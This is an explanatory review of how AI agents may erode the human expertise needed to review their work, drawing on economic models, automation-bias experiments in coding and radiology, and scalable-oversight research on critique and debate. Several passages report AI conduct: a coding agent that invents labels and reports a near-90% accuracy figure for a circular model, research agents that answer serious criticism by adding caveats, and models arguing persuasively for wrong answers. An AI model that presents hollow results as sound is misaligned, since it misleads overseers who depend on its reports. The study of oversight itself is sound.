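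The rule and the worked example together give a rough idea of when checking would stop. Suppose an inspection is 80% reliable and 500 is at stake, so checking is worth up to 400 an item. It costs 200 at first. If reviewers' pay doesn't change and nobody gets simulated practice, people keep checking for about 27 years, until experience has halved and the cost passes 400. The cost eventually reaches about 617. With simulated practice, it levels off at about 286 and checking continues indefinitely.

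Cao also gives a case in which checking failed for reasons other than a lack of skill. A field report on submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, found fabricated citations in at least 50 of the 300 papers it examined. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of those papers without noticing. Any of them could have looked up the references, but Cao argues that doing so for every paper takes more time than reviewers have. Lawyers do check AI-written briefs for invented cases, because courts have punished some who didn't. Penalties raise Δq, so they can keep people checking even as the cost of checking rises, but only while there are people who know how to check.

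Catalini and colleagues worry that firms will face too little of this pressure. They call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "runaway risk zone". A firm that uses such work unchecked keeps the savings, while others bear part of the damage when something goes wrong. Their remedies include liability rules, better tools for seeing what agents did, and simulated practice. They think having AI check AI is tempting but creates false confidence, because both systems can miss the same errors.

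### When novices learn from weaker mentors

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026), Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School, instead takes the view that becoming an expert depends on whom a novice works with. Ide treats expertise as tacit knowledge, which nobody can fully write down, and novices learn it by working beside someone who has it.

People in the model live through two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices start out identical, with no savings, while experts differ in skill. To produce anything, an expert needs a fixed set of routine tasks done. Machines can do some of them, and novices have to do the rest. Each novice works for one expert and enters the next period with that expert's level of skill.

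Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each expert who runs a project needs two novices. Only 50 experts can find enough help. These are the 50 most skilled, because novices accept lower pay to learn from them. Each passes on their skill to two novices, so the next generation has two experts as skilled as each of the top 50. The methods of the weaker half are lost, and average skill rises.

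If machines then take over more of the routine work, so that each expert needs only 1.25 novices, there are enough novices for 80 experts. Output rises at once, because machines do the newly automated tasks better and 30 more experts become productive. But those 30 are the weakest of the 80, and they now train part of the next generation. Every novice still has a job and a mentor, though some of the mentors are worse than before.

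If a project has N tasks and machines do I of them, each expert has N − I novices, and in the long run output grows by a factor of (N − I)^θ per generation. The exponent θ measures how far the best experts are ahead of the rest. If θ is 0.5, output grows by 41% per generation with two novices per expert and by 12% with 1.25. With one novice per expert, each generation only replaces the one before it, and growth stops. With fewer than one novice per expert, some novices have no mentor.

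The early gains can hide the slowdown for a long time. In one of Ide's illustrations, automation reduces the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2, and machines are twice as productive as novices at the tasks they take over. Output is at first 68% higher than it would have been without automation. The gain falls to 41% after one generation and 19% after two, and it is gone after three. After four generations, output is 16% lower than without automation.

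### Why the best experts automate too much

Novices would want to prevent this if they could. A place with a top expert is valuable because it raises their later earnings and lets them attract novices of their own at low wages. Some would pay for it, but they have no savings, and they can't borrow because a bank can't repossess knowledge from someone who stops paying. The most a novice can offer is to work for free, and that offer loses its value when a machine does the same tasks better.

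When deciding whether to automate a novice's work, the best experts compare the machine with what the novice produces today and ignore most of what the novice would later produce and teach. Ide shows that automation can leave society worse off overall if people give enough weight to future income. This result already counts the gains to the present generation, so it is a stronger claim than saying that automation harms future generations.

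Automation can also make skill spread faster. If machines save experts time, each expert may be able to run more projects, even though each project needs fewer novices. For example, if automation cuts the number of novices per project from four to three but lets an expert run two projects instead of one, the expert trains six novices instead of four.

Ide gives two reasons why this might not happen. Machines may be only slightly better than the novices they replace and so save little time, or the slowest human on the project may still determine how long the expert has to supervise it. There may be a third reason when the machines are AI agents. The model assumes that a machine's work takes less supervision than a novice's because the machine is more productive. If experts have to review agents' work closely, they will spend much of the time saved on review and may have little left for taking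 on more novices. Ide thinks early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement than expansion. That evidence consists mostly of employment records, which don't show whom juniors work for.

AI that helps novices do their existing tasks faster gives output a one-time boost. It raises long-run growth only if it also frees experts to run more projects and take on more novices, and the same is true of improvements to the machines themselves. Technology that creates new tasks for novices does raise growth, provided the tasks are valuable enough for experts to adopt it. Ide leaves for future work the case of AI that directly spreads expertise, which might narrow the performance gap between experts or help novices learn by giving them many examples and answering their questions. Agents can already do some of both, and either could change the result.

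### How much mentoring would have to disappear

The main text of the June 2026 version has no calibration. An earlier draft from the same year includes a rough calculation of how far the number of novices per expert would have to fall to wipe out the gains from AI after one generation. The formula is

required fall = 1 − (output after adoption / output before)^(−1/θ)

with θ set to 0.5 to match the spread of earnings in the United States. Ide took the gains from two projections made in 2024. One, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, implies a one-off increase in output of 1.18% over ten years. The number of novices per expert would then have to fall by only 2.3% to cancel it. A more optimistic projection by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel implies an increase of 11.67% and a required fall of 19.8%.

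Acemoglu's projection assumes that AI affects 5% of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel's assumes 30%. Each figure is larger than the fall in mentoring that would cancel the projected gains, so Ide concludes that the trade-off could matter. The comparison is a weak test, since AI may help with a task without replacing the novice who does it. The projections also predate today's coding agents. Better agents could bring larger gains, which would take a larger loss of mentoring to cancel, but they could also displace more novices.

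Stopping growth would take a bigger change. Ide used published estimates that the United States had 1.56 workers for each first-level manager in 1990 and 1.31 in 2010. For growth to stop, the ratio would have to fall to one, which is 36% below the 1990 level and 24% below the 2010 level. If new ideas also contribute to growth, the required falls are about 49% and 40%. The ratio fell by 16% between 1990 and 2010, long before AI agents were in use, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

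Workers per manager is also a poor measure of the model's key quantity, which is how many novices learn from the *most skilled* experts. The average across all managers can stay the same while novices move from the best firms to mediocre ones. Ide mentions anecdotal reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to have trouble attracting them, but nobody has systematically tracked such moves.

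The model is least realistic about how people learn. In it, novices become as good as their mentors whatever work they do, and every routine task gives them the same access to the mentor's knowledge. Under these assumptions, juniors who watch an agent work would learn as much as juniors who write code, as long as their mentors were equally good. Ide points out that automating a menial task that teaches nothing would not harm learning. It would help to know which routine tasks teach future reviewers nothing.

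### When training no longer pays

In the 1960s, the economist Gary Becker explained why firms have a reason not to pay for training in skills that are useful at many firms. Workers can take those skills to a competitor. A company that spends two years teaching someone to review code has to pay them the market wage afterwards or lose them, so it can't recover what it spent. Becker concluded that workers would have to bear the cost of such training themselves, usually by accepting low pay while they learned.

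Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a bargain in which juniors do menial tasks in exchange for training. A junior lawyer, for example, spends long days reviewing documents and in return learns how to run a case. The senior lawyer has a reason to teach slowly, because a junior who knew everything would leave. AI threatens this bargain by doing the menial tasks. A junior is then useful to the senior only after learning enough to do better than the AI.

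Whether the bargain survives depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio:

expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained graduate / output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

If the ratio is above e (about 2.718), careers are at least as profitable as they were before AI, and training takes a fixed length of time. If it is below e, the senior has less knowledge left to sell and training gets shorter. Further advances in AI can then cause careers to collapse.

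It may seem odd for Euler's number to turn up in a theory of careers. A simplified version of the bargain shows where it comes from. Suppose a trained worker produces 100 a year indefinitely, the interest rate is 10%, and juniors work unpaid until their training ends. A junior can leave at any time and earn whatever they are able to produce. The senior has to teach slowly enough that waiting for the full 100 is always at least as attractive as leaving. With T years of training left, this means the junior can know enough to produce at most

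100 × e^(−0.1 × T)

a year. That is about 37 when ten years remain and 61 when five remain.

The junior's output therefore grows by 10% a year. Future output is also worth 10% less for each year the senior has to wait, so the two cancel out, and every year of training is worth the same to the senior at the outset: the junior's starting output. The total is

value to the senior = 100 × T × e^(−0.1 × T)

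Longer training gives the senior more years of free work, but the junior has to start from a lower level. The total is highest when T is 10 years, which is 1 divided by the interest rate. The junior then starts at 100/e, or about 37. A different interest rate would change the best length of training, but the best starting level would still be the graduate's output divided by e.

AI makes no difference to this plan if a novice producing 37 can already outperform it. If AI is better than that, the senior has to start the junior at a higher level, because nobody gains from work that AI does better. The simplified bargain then gives these results:

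| Output needed to outperform AI | Expertise leverage ratio | Length of training | Value to the senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 10 years | 368 |
| 50 | 2 | 6.9 years | 347 |
| 80 | 1.25 | 2.2 years | 179 |
| 95 | 1.05 | 6 months | 49 |

If teaching a junior takes time worth 200 to the senior, training is still worthwhile in the second row but not in the third. The drop is small at first and then steep, so seniors might keep taking on juniors through several generations of AI systems and then stop rather suddenly.

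The bargain can survive a ratio below e. Suppose AI also makes trained workers more productive, so that a graduate produces 120 instead of 100, and a novice has to produce 60 to outperform the AI. The ratio is only 2, but the senior gains 416, more than before AI existed. The bargain is safe above e, but below it the outcome depends on how much AI helps experts as well as how much it replaces novices.

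In this simplified version, experts with shorter training know just as much as before. They finish sooner because the senior has to give away more knowledge at the beginning. This assumes that seniors can pass on knowledge as fast as they like, which may be true of the leap-year rule in an insurance contract, since it takes a minute to explain, but is much less plausible for a habit like testing extreme cases. If learning takes a minimum amount of time, a senior would have to support a junior through years in which the AI does everything better, and the bargain would fail earlier than the table suggests.

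The ratio also measures how much people produce, but a junior could be useful in other ways. Someone who can't yet write code as well as an agent might still do the first check of the agent's work, and this would give them a new way to pay for their training. It won't help much where checking the work takes nearly as much skill as doing it.

### Where the models disagree

All three models allow agents to reduce the supply of experts, and all three also have conditions under which the supply holds up.

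| Model | Expertise holds up if | Expertise is in danger if | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalini and colleagues | Real and simulated practice together stay near their old level | Practice falls and nothing replaces it | Hours of practice per junior, and how much a simulated hour teaches |
| Ide | The best experts train at least as many novices as before | They train fewer, with growth ending at one novice per expert | Novices per top expert |
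| Garicano and Rayo | Graduates produce more than e times as much as a novice who just outperforms AI | The ratio approaches 1 and experts gain little from AI | Output of graduates and of those novices |

Ide's model and Catalini and colleagues' equation can make opposite predictions about the same company. At a software company where agents write all the code, each of the best engineers might take on twice as many juniors, who sit in on design meetings and read what the agents produce. Ide's model predicts that expertise would spread faster, because more people would be learning from the best engineers. Catalini and colleagues' equation predicts that it would decline unless the company added simulated practice, because the juniors would no longer do the work themselves. Both predictions would reverse for a company that gave its juniors plenty of coding exercises but no contact with senior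 engineers. Few employers are likely to go to either extreme, but many could do more of one than the other, and comparing the reviewers they produce would be a good test of the models.

The models also differ on whether lost skill comes back. In Catalini and colleagues' equation, restoring practice always eventually restores the stock of skill, because people can build experience without a teacher. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that workers gain skill through the tasks they perform, but in its model the same economy can settle into either a high-learning or a low-learning state. If that is right, a profession in the low-learning state might not recover just because employers started hiring juniors again.

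If Garicano and Rayo are right, hiring would probably change first, because a senior can stop taking on juniors as soon as training them is no longer worthwhile. The other two mechanisms could be well under way before they affected hiring.

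## Experiments on who notices wrong AI output

A shrinking supply of experienced people is a problem for review only if those people notice mistakes that others miss. Researchers can test whether they do by giving the same wrong output to people with different amounts of experience. Few of these experiments have involved agents. Most used software that suggests a diagnosis from a medical image, or made-up suggestions that participants believed came from such software.

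People miss mistakes for different reasons. With the insurance code that divides by 365 in a leap year, a reviewer may miss the mistake because they don't know the contract's rule. They may know the rule but skim past the line that breaks it. Or they may suspect a mistake but defer to the agent, assuming it had a good reason.

A count of missed mistakes doesn't show why reviewers missed them, because they approve the bad code whatever the reason. Some experiments give clues. People who change a correct answer after seeing the machine's wrong one are probably deferring to it. People who find a mistake as soon as they are told what kind to look for hadn't looked properly before, while those who still can't find it probably lack the knowledge to recognize it.

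### A model of who will leave the company

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use a coding agent on a task the company had once set for data science job applicants. The participants had 30 minutes and GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas the applicants had several days and no AI.

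The task was to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave. The dataset described people's working patterns, such as their hours in meetings, but had no column recording who had left. The instructions said so, and added that dealing with this gap was part of the task. When Ma and colleagues gave the instructions to the agent in a single prompt, it filled the gap in a way that made the result worthless. The fault is called label leakage, and it works like this:

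1. The agent needs something to predict, so it makes up a rule. For example, people who work long evenings and have few meetings are likely to leave.
2. It applies the rule to every employee and marks those who fit as leavers. This mark is the label.
3. It trains a model to predict the label from a set of columns that includes evening hours and meetings.
4. It tests the model on employees it had set aside, and the model gets 90% or more of them right.

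The model has only learned the agent's rule. Testing it on held-out employees doesn't help, because their labels come from the same rule.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and the rule marks 120 of them as leavers. A model that learned the rule perfectly would score 100% against these labels, though some random noise in the labels might lower that to 90%. Now suppose 100 people really left that year, for reasons unrelated to evenings or meetings. By chance, about 12 of them would be among the 120. The model would be right about those 12 and about 792 of the people who stayed, or 80.4% of the workforce, while a prediction that nobody would leave would be right for 90%.

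Some repairs don't work either. An agent may combine several columns into a risk score, derive the label from the score and then delete the score before training, but the model can still learn the rule from the original columns. Using earlier weeks to predict a label based on a later week is sounder, although the label is still a guess about who leaves.

Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on their own ratings of their experience and skill in data science. Five of the novices held senior jobs as designers, product managers or software engineers, so they were more like senior programmers checking hospital codes than new graduates.

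Fifteen people got as far as training a model. Eleven of the models had label leakage, and none of the people who submitted them noticed. The leakage affected seven of the nine novices' models and four of the six experts'. These groups are so small that one more expert model with leakage would have put the experts' rate above the novices'.

The gap was wider when the researchers asked people about their own work. They scored each participant's answers on five points, including what the label consisted of, which variables the model used and whether it was circular. Experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. One of ten novices could explain which variables their model used, compared with four of seven experts. Two experts, both data scientists, and no novices recognised the circularity.

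This barely showed in the finished notebooks. Novices' notebooks scored 14.6% higher for completeness on average, and half the novices delivered a fully working program with example outputs, compared with two of the eight experts. A manager who checked only that all the required parts were there would have preferred the novices' work. Experts scored slightly higher on validity, which measured how soundly the data and the model were handled (59% against 50%).

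Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding because they left almost everything to the agent and never used their knowledge of data science. One of them ran three subagents, looked at none of their intermediate reasoning and ran out of time before reviewing the result. This person told the researchers, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code."

Some novices had the opposite problem, deferring to the agent because they lacked the knowledge to judge its work. One designer read through the agent's output but admitted that they "cannot really pick out issues". Their notebook scored 38% for validity, below the novice average. Another designer asked the agent questions throughout the session, but expected to reach a point where "I just have to trust it and let it go".

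One interview question required almost no expertise, only careful reading, and experts did about as badly on it as novices. Three of eight experts and five of twelve novices couldn't say whether the dataset recorded who had left, although the answer was in the instructions.

Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. All the participants came from one company and did one task, and the experts' understanding scores varied widely. Expertise was self-reported, and a quarter of the questions used to measure it asked how often people used AI for data science, so the measure partly reflects familiarity with AI.

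### Seeded errors in a plan and a notebook

After the main task, the same 20 people worked for 30 minutes without AI. They improved a written plan and criticised a finished notebook, both of which the instructions presented as an agent's work. The documents addressed a different question, how employees' use of Copilot related to the time they spent in meetings and on email. The researchers had placed eight errors in them, five in both documents and three only in the notebook.

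| Seeded error | People who found it in either document | People who found it in the notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who didn't use Copilot removed from the data | 14 | 5 |
| Only one measure of Copilot use considered | 12 | 8 |
| Employees compared only by department | 12 | 9 |
| Correlations presented to managers as a bar chart | 8 | 4 |
| Arbitrary cut-off for a correlation treated as a conclusion | 5 | 2 |
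| Chart axis that makes tiny differences look large | 3 | 3 |
| Code that doesn't do what the text describes | 0 | 0 |
| Text that never mentions that the correlations were near zero | 0 | 0 |

The first five errors are visible in the text. To find the last three, a reviewer has to compare a claim with the code or numbers behind it. People had two chances to find most of the visible errors, so it is fairer to compare results from the notebook alone, where they found the visible errors in 28 of 100 possible cases and the others in 3 of 60.

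For the last error in the table, the notebook reported correlations of about −0.005, which is practically no relationship, but its interpretation discussed only what a high or a negative correlation would mean. None of the eight experts mentioned this. At least some of them very likely knew how to interpret −0.005, so they probably didn't compare the text with the number.

Some participants may instead have noticed an error but thought it too minor to include, because they were writing their criticism of the notebook as the next prompt for an agent. The paper doesn't break down the other errors by expertise, so the results don't show whether experts found more of the visible ones.

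### Wrong advice about medical images

Radiology has better measures of experience, because hospitals record how long doctors have trained and in what. The software in these experiments only assesses images, so it isn't an agent. The reader, the person who interprets the image, can examine the same image directly.

In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

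In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents (doctors training as radiologists) written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases instead of images. Each description came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. For each case, half the residents saw the right estimate and half saw a deliberately wrong one. The residents chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or another screening in a year. The advanced residents had all completed a rotation in breast imaging.

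In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on 20 brain scans. Each reader examined every scan twice, once with a commercial AI product and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the software had marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

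For *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers. Participants first said whether anything was wrong in X-rays of arms and hands. They then saw a map of the areas that had influenced the software, followed by the software's answer, and could change their own.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for Kim and colleagues, where it gives the percentage of falsely marked spots that readers rated as certainly clear.

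| Experiment | Readers | Comparison | With wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 79.7 (correct advice) | 19.8 |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3 (correct advice) | 24.8 |
| | Very experienced | 82.3 (correct advice) | 45.5 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early residents | 77.3 (correct advice) | 45.3 |
| | Advanced residents | 90.7 (correct advice) | 89.3 |
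| Kim and colleagues | Inexperienced | 63.3 (no AI) | 23.3 |
| | Moderately experienced | 60.0 (no AI) | 46.7 |
| | Very experienced | 63.3 (no AI) | 63.3 |
| Rainey and colleagues | Students | 59.0 (no AI) | 49.4 |
| | Qualified radiographers | 68.6 (no AI) | 64.3 |

The less experienced group lost more accuracy in every experiment. But even the very experienced readers in the mammography experiment gave the wrong answer more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

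A reader who always copied the machine would score 100% when its advice was correct and 0% when it was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment came fairly close to that. However, every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 images with wrong advice they would have got right alone. Those whose scores fell most may have given up a correct opinion or never had one.

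The experiment with residents suggests that lack of knowledge was part of the problem. Even when the AI's estimates were correct, early residents put only 57.3% of cases in the right category of suspicion, compared with 88.0% for advanced residents. For cancers, the early residents' figure was 44.0%. Both groups rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced residents' median was 5 for correct estimates and 1 for wrong ones, so they could tell which were wrong. The early residents' medians were 4 and 3, so they had some doubts about the wrong estimates, but they often followed them anyway. The advanced residents had both more years of training and the rotation, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

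Kim and colleagues' results look more like pure deference, because the inexperienced readers seem to have given up correct answers after seeing the software's marks. Of 30 spots that the software falsely marked as aneurysms, these readers rated 19 as certainly clear when working alone, as many as the very experienced readers did. With the marks shown, the inexperienced readers rated only 7 as clear.

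However, when working alone, the inexperienced readers found only 69% of the real aneurysms, while the very experienced found 94%. The inexperienced readers may have rated some spots as clear because they hadn't noticed anything there. When the software marked a harmless loop in an artery, they had to tell it apart from an aneurysm, perhaps for the first time, and couldn't. If so, their lack of knowledge would have shown only once the software marked something.

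Following the software was also fairly sensible for them. With its help they found all the real aneurysms, though they also raised more false alarms. Someone who would often be wrong alone can make fewer mistakes overall by deferring to a usually reliable machine. This is a problem for an employer who wants that person to check the machine's work.

Wrong output did less damage in Rainey and colleagues' experiment. This may be because people gave their own answer before they saw the software's, whereas Kim and colleagues told readers to look at the software's marks first. It may also be because the software was right on only 12 of the 21 sets of X-rays, and participants' trust in it fell during the experiment. Students changed their minds after seeing the software's answer 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for qualified staff, but the difference in accuracy between the two groups was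 not statistically significant. Reviewers of an agent's work usually see its answer before they have one of their own, so experiments that show the machine's answer first are probably closer to their situation.

### An experiment where experience made no difference

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues showed 92 radiologists 15 mammograms with an invented AI suggestion for each breast. The radiologists chose the right category 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong. The researchers found no significant difference by experience of reading mammograms. This contrasts with the results in the earlier table, even though Dratsch and Rezazade Mehrizi worked on both experiments.

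Few of the participants were specialists, which may be part of the explanation. More than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week.

The way the paper measures error may also hide a difference between more and less experienced radiologists. It seems to count ratings that are too high as positive and ratings that are too low as negative, so they cancel out in the average. Although 36% of the decisions were wrong by at least one category, the average error was 0.06 categories for radiologists who had used diagnostic software a lot and 0.05 for those who hadn't. If the comparison by mammography experience used the same measure, a group that made half as many mistakes in both directions would have had nearly the same average. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that experience doesn't help, though it is good evidence that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in general.

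It also tested two remedies. Some radiologists saw explanations of the suggestions, such as a map of suspicious areas, and others watched a video about the weaknesses of medical AI. Neither remedy made a significant difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the medical evidence, mentions a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians with training in AI literacy. General knowledge about AI may not help much in deciding whether a particular suggestion is wrong. Sánchez also cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

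### Whether people look less

Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence of whether people looked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues, published in July 2026. Ten readers examined mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with commercial AI software. The software missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases, and on those cases the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it.

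An unmarked cancer is an omission, like the dropped sales records, so there is nothing on the screen to disagree with.

The cameras showed that readers looked slightly less at these images when they had the software. They fixed their gaze on a point about 6% less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and held it for about 4% less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56), while the detection rate fell by almost half. Readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the software hadn't marked them. Or they may have examined most of the image as usual but skipped the part with the cancer, which an average wouldn't show.

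Readers in Kim and colleagues' experiment also spent less time on each scan when they had the software, at every level of experience. The very experienced readers went from 153.5 seconds to 117.9 without becoming less accurate. Many readers assumed that the manufacturer had designed the software to catch as many aneurysms as possible, and they worried little about what it might miss. The experiment focused on false alarms, so it did not really test whether their confidence was justified.

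### Experts who knew the question already

In another experiment, the reviewers had spent months on the question they were checking. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers on AI. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading conference.

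The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had handled all the engineering, so the main faults weren't broken code. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signals were useful. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the other, called one of its measures "weak and potentially circular", a fault closely related to the attrition label.

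An AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers had raised many of the same objections, but it listed them among numerous minor ones. The agents treated all the objections as similarly important, and they responded to serious criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The human experts recognised which faults were fatal. Counting how many seeded errors a reviewer finds doesn't measure this skill, because a reviewer gets the same credit for spotting a poorly chosen chart as for spotting a conclusion that doesn't follow.

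The experts caught bad work here, but less experienced reviewers might have caught it too. Kirgis and colleagues didn't include any for comparison, and some of the faults were easy to see. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, and both reviewers complained that the writing was hard to follow. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question.

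Experts also don't normally review this way. A review like Nguyen's or Africa's takes days, while ordinary reviewers have a few hours and may never have worked on the question. The paper cites two tests, in 2014 and 2021, in which one conference sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions.

### What experience helps with

Research on code review without AI suggests why experience sometimes makes little difference. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to look for security holes in a small web application with seven known ones. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real holes also tended to report more false ones, so some may just have been more willing to report a possible hole.

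People who have programmed for years may have done little security work, and records from the Chromium browser project suggest that this more specific experience matters. Files were less likely to have security holes if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews of security fixes. This is a correlation, but it fits the other evidence. The two people who recognised the circular attrition model were data scientists, and the residents who resisted wrong estimates had done a rotation in breast imaging.

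In an online experiment with 150 people, most of them developers with at least three years' experience, asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find the security flaw. Many of them evidently knew enough to find it but hadn't been looking for that kind of problem. In a similar experiment with 146 people, many participants missed the lack of a check on user input even when reminded to focus on security, unless the code made it easy to picture an attack. They probably lacked the knowledge to recognize the problem.

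It isn't clear that experience makes people check more carefully. An analysis of past code reviews found that reviewers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss a security hole. They may have been given the most difficult changes, so the finding doesn't prove that experience made them careless. But together with the experts who didn't examine their agent's work, it suggests that whether people check carefully depends at least as much on instructions, time and habit as on skill. Employers can change the instructions and the time allowed fairly quickly.

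Experience seems to reduce deference to AI, mainly because it gives people grounds for disagreeing. An advanced resident who can tell from the description that a lump is probably cancer has a reason to distrust a low risk estimate from the AI. But experience doesn't remove other motives for deferring, such as concern about possible legal consequences, and neither would more training. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled for that reason to follow up a finding by the software, even if they doubted it.

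People can also resist wrong advice simply because they ignore all advice. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues point out that their experiment measured only whether decisions were correct, so it can't show whether participants reconsidered carefully or dismissed the machine out of habit. Someone with that habit would do well in an experiment full of wrong suggestions but badly in a hospital where the software is usually right.

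The medical results may also overstate how well experts can review agents' work. A radiologist can form an opinion of a scan in two or three minutes and compare it with the software's answer. Nobody can form their own opinion that quickly about several days of an agent's research or thousands of lines of code. Some of the experts in Ma and colleagues' experiment tried to keep an independent view by exploring the data themselves and building the analysis in small steps, but they got much less done. The seven people who understood their notebooks best had completed 30% of the required work on average, while the others had completed 76%. Some of that gap exists because an unfinished notebook has less in it to explain. Still, an employer who rewards finished work would discourage experts from using the skill that makes them better reviewers.

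## Experiments in which AI helps or replaces the reviewer

A shortage of senior reviewers would matter much less if AI could supply the skill that junior reviewers lack. An AI system might point out the faults in an agent's work, so that a less expert person only has to confirm them, or it might do the whole review itself. Research on helping the reviewer is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are.

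### Critique, consultancy and debate

Researchers have tried three main ways to help a judge who lacks expertise. In critique, a model lists the faults it finds in a piece of work. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one.

Suppose a junior reviewer has to approve the insurance code that divides by 365 in a leap year. A critique could point to the line with the wrong divisor. A consultant could defend the line by saying that 365 is a common convention, which sounds reasonable to anyone who hasn't read the contract. In a debate, the opposing model could quote the clause that requires the actual number of days, and the reviewer would only have to read it. But if neither model had the contract, both sides might sound equally plausible.

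Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Other researchers found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and in 2024 McAleese and colleagues found the same for AI-written code. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the critic models also reported flaws that didn't exist.

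*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed Bowman's data and offered a less encouraging explanation for the result. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have answered by themselves when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, but it takes no skill at judging the model, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

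### Laypeople as judges

Three later experiments tested such methods on people who knew little about the questions. The models answered questions or argued about claims, and none of the experiments involved agents. The judges chose between two answers, so guessing would have been right half the time.

Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants knew that the AI model was usually right, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. Everyone could question the model, but half first read its arguments for both answers, a very short form of debate.

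In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments, and chose 507 participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. In both experiments, the consultant argued for the right answer half the time.

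The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the help.

| Experiment | Help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | Conversation with the model | 55 (both groups together) | 69 |
| | Arguments for both answers, then conversation | | 73 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| | Debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
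| | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |

Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from showing people both arguments. Someone who copied the model every time would have scored 75%, slightly more than the people who questioned it. The arguments seemed to help on the questions where the model was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

More time didn't solve the problem in a second experiment, in which 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of them also got a list of points to look up, written by the model whose answers they were checking. Those with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without it and 75% for the model. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

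Debate looks better in the other two experiments, partly because the consultants were unreliable. When a judge in Rahman and colleagues' experiment started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge switched about half the time. Deferring to a consultant who was wrong in half the sessions was a poor strategy. Someone reviewing an agent's work is usually in the position of Recchia and colleagues' participants, whose model was right often enough to make deference a good strategy. The advantage of debate over consultancy was also much smaller among COVID-19 skeptics (69.0% against 64.3%) and not statistically significant.

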